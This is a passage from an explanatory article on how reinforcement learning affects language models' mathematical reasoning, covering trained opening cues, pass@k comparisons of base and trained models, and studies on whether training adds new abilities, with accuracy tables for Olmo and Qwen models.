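### How much a cue changes after training

Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, the probability of Olmo's cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and the probability of Qwen's cue rose from 0.04 to 0.58. The base and trained models' predictions differed most for the first two tokens and mostly agreed after that, given the same preceding text.

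The researchers then had one version of Olmo-3-7B write the opening and another write the rest. The opening ended two tokens after the first blank line.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |

Almost all the benefit of this training came from the choice of opening. The trained model was hardly better than the base model when it had to continue the base model's opening. A prompt that makes the trained model start differently could therefore lower its performance by far more than the 3 points in the invented example.

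The next table gives MATH-500 accuracy with and without the cue. "Training prompt" is the wording used during reinforcement learning, and "other prompt" asks for the same solution in a different format.

| Model | Prompt | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, base | Training prompt | 42.2% | 77.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, trained | Training prompt | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B, trained | Other prompt | 52.8% | 77.5% |
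| Olmo-3-32B, base | Training prompt | 69.8% | 85.2% |
| Olmo-3-32B, trained | Training prompt | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| Olmo-3-32B, trained | Other prompt | 54.3% | 92.4% |

With the training prompt, adding the cue didn't improve scores, and this wasn't only because they were already high. On 30 harder problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.2% without the cue and 34.4% with it. Given 16 attempts per problem, the model solved 68.6% at least once, so there were better answers the cue could have selected.

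With the other prompt, the cue added 25 to 38 points. The selection learned through reinforcement learning depended partly on the wording of the prompt. Training on more varied prompts would presumably reduce this dependence, but the experiment did not test that.

Wang and colleagues also tried cues on released models with full post-training. With thinking off, a good cue raised accuracy by 7 points in Qwen3-4B and 6 in Qwen3-14B. With thinking on, it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, though the models already scored about 96% and had little room to improve. Openings that had helped the corresponding base models lowered accuracy by 10 and 7 points with thinking on, and cut answers to about a third of their usual length. As with expert and toddler personas, cues could lower accuracy more than they raised it, but these cues did not instruct the model to answer badly.

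### Many attempts at the same problem

A single attempt per problem can't show whether a model is unable to find the answer or just rarely finds it. *Pass@k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A solution that appears in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256.

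In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base and trained models this way on mathematics, code and problems with images. For code and images, the starting models had already had instruction training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given more attempts, usually tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

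Lucky guesses could inflate these results, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest mathematics problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The code results support the same conclusion, and a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

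They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more typical ones, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more common. They checked only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 grade-school problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved each one within 64 attempts.

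In Yue and colleagues' tests of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained model's accuracy on one attempt was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. This gap is a rough upper limit on what better selection could add. A prompt is unlikely to come close to it, because a prompt has to favour the right solution before anyone has checked it.

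Training can also put some solutions out of reach. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. The formula does not predict this fall, because it raises the odds of a right answer on every problem the base model sometimes solves. But real training samples only a few attempts per problem, and changes that help with one problem can hurt another. Raising the temperature to restore the trained model's variety did not close the gap, so lower variety explains only part of it. Adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much lower.

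This limits what a prompt can recover from a trained model. If training has made a correct solution extremely rare, asking the model to answer as an expert will probably not produce it, even though the base model would have found it after enough attempts.

### Can training add abilities?

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed how likely a behaviour was before reinforcement learning began. In one task, a model earned a reward only for producing a particular film quotation.

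| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, first taught the quotation | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, first taught the quotation | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

When the model never produced the quotation, training had nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains the same problem for a common method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers. If every answer in the group earns 0, the average is also 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

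Partial credit can overcome this problem. Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for text that came closer to the quotation, and its success rate rose to nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it had solved in 3.9% of attempts before training. Its success rate rose to 10.2% when they rewarded only the final answer, and to 92.2% when they also rewarded five intermediate steps. They conclude that a detailed, accurate reward can teach a model to do something it almost never did before.

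The AIME result supports that conclusion less than it appears to. A model that succeeds in 3.9% of attempts would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve it. When Clay and colleagues first suppressed the right answer until it never appeared, even partial credit did not bring it back, though the model recovered some of the steps. They also trained and tested on the same single problem, and the reward contained information about how to solve it.

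Cai and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can learn to solve problems its base version can't solve even in many attempts. In each of three rounds, they found problems near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a few teacher-written solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, average pass@256 on competition mathematics rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the teacher may have supplied the new ability. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

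Long training may expand what a model can solve, even without a teacher. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that sustained training produced a modest real gain in reasoning and a much larger gain from better formatting. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what a model could solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues make this claim in the title of *ProRL* (2025), but the title of *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as constraining language models.

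These positions are partly compatible, because failing in 256 attempts doesn't prove that a model lacks a solution. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of not appearing in 256. Long training could find it and reinforce it over many rounds until it became the default. Each round would only select from what the model could already produce, but the final model would reliably solve a problem that the base model almost never solved.

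A prompt is more like a single round, so it could not do the same for the base model. Once long training has made the solution the default, asking for expertise can add little on that problem, while a prompt that disrupts the solution could undo nearly all of the gain.
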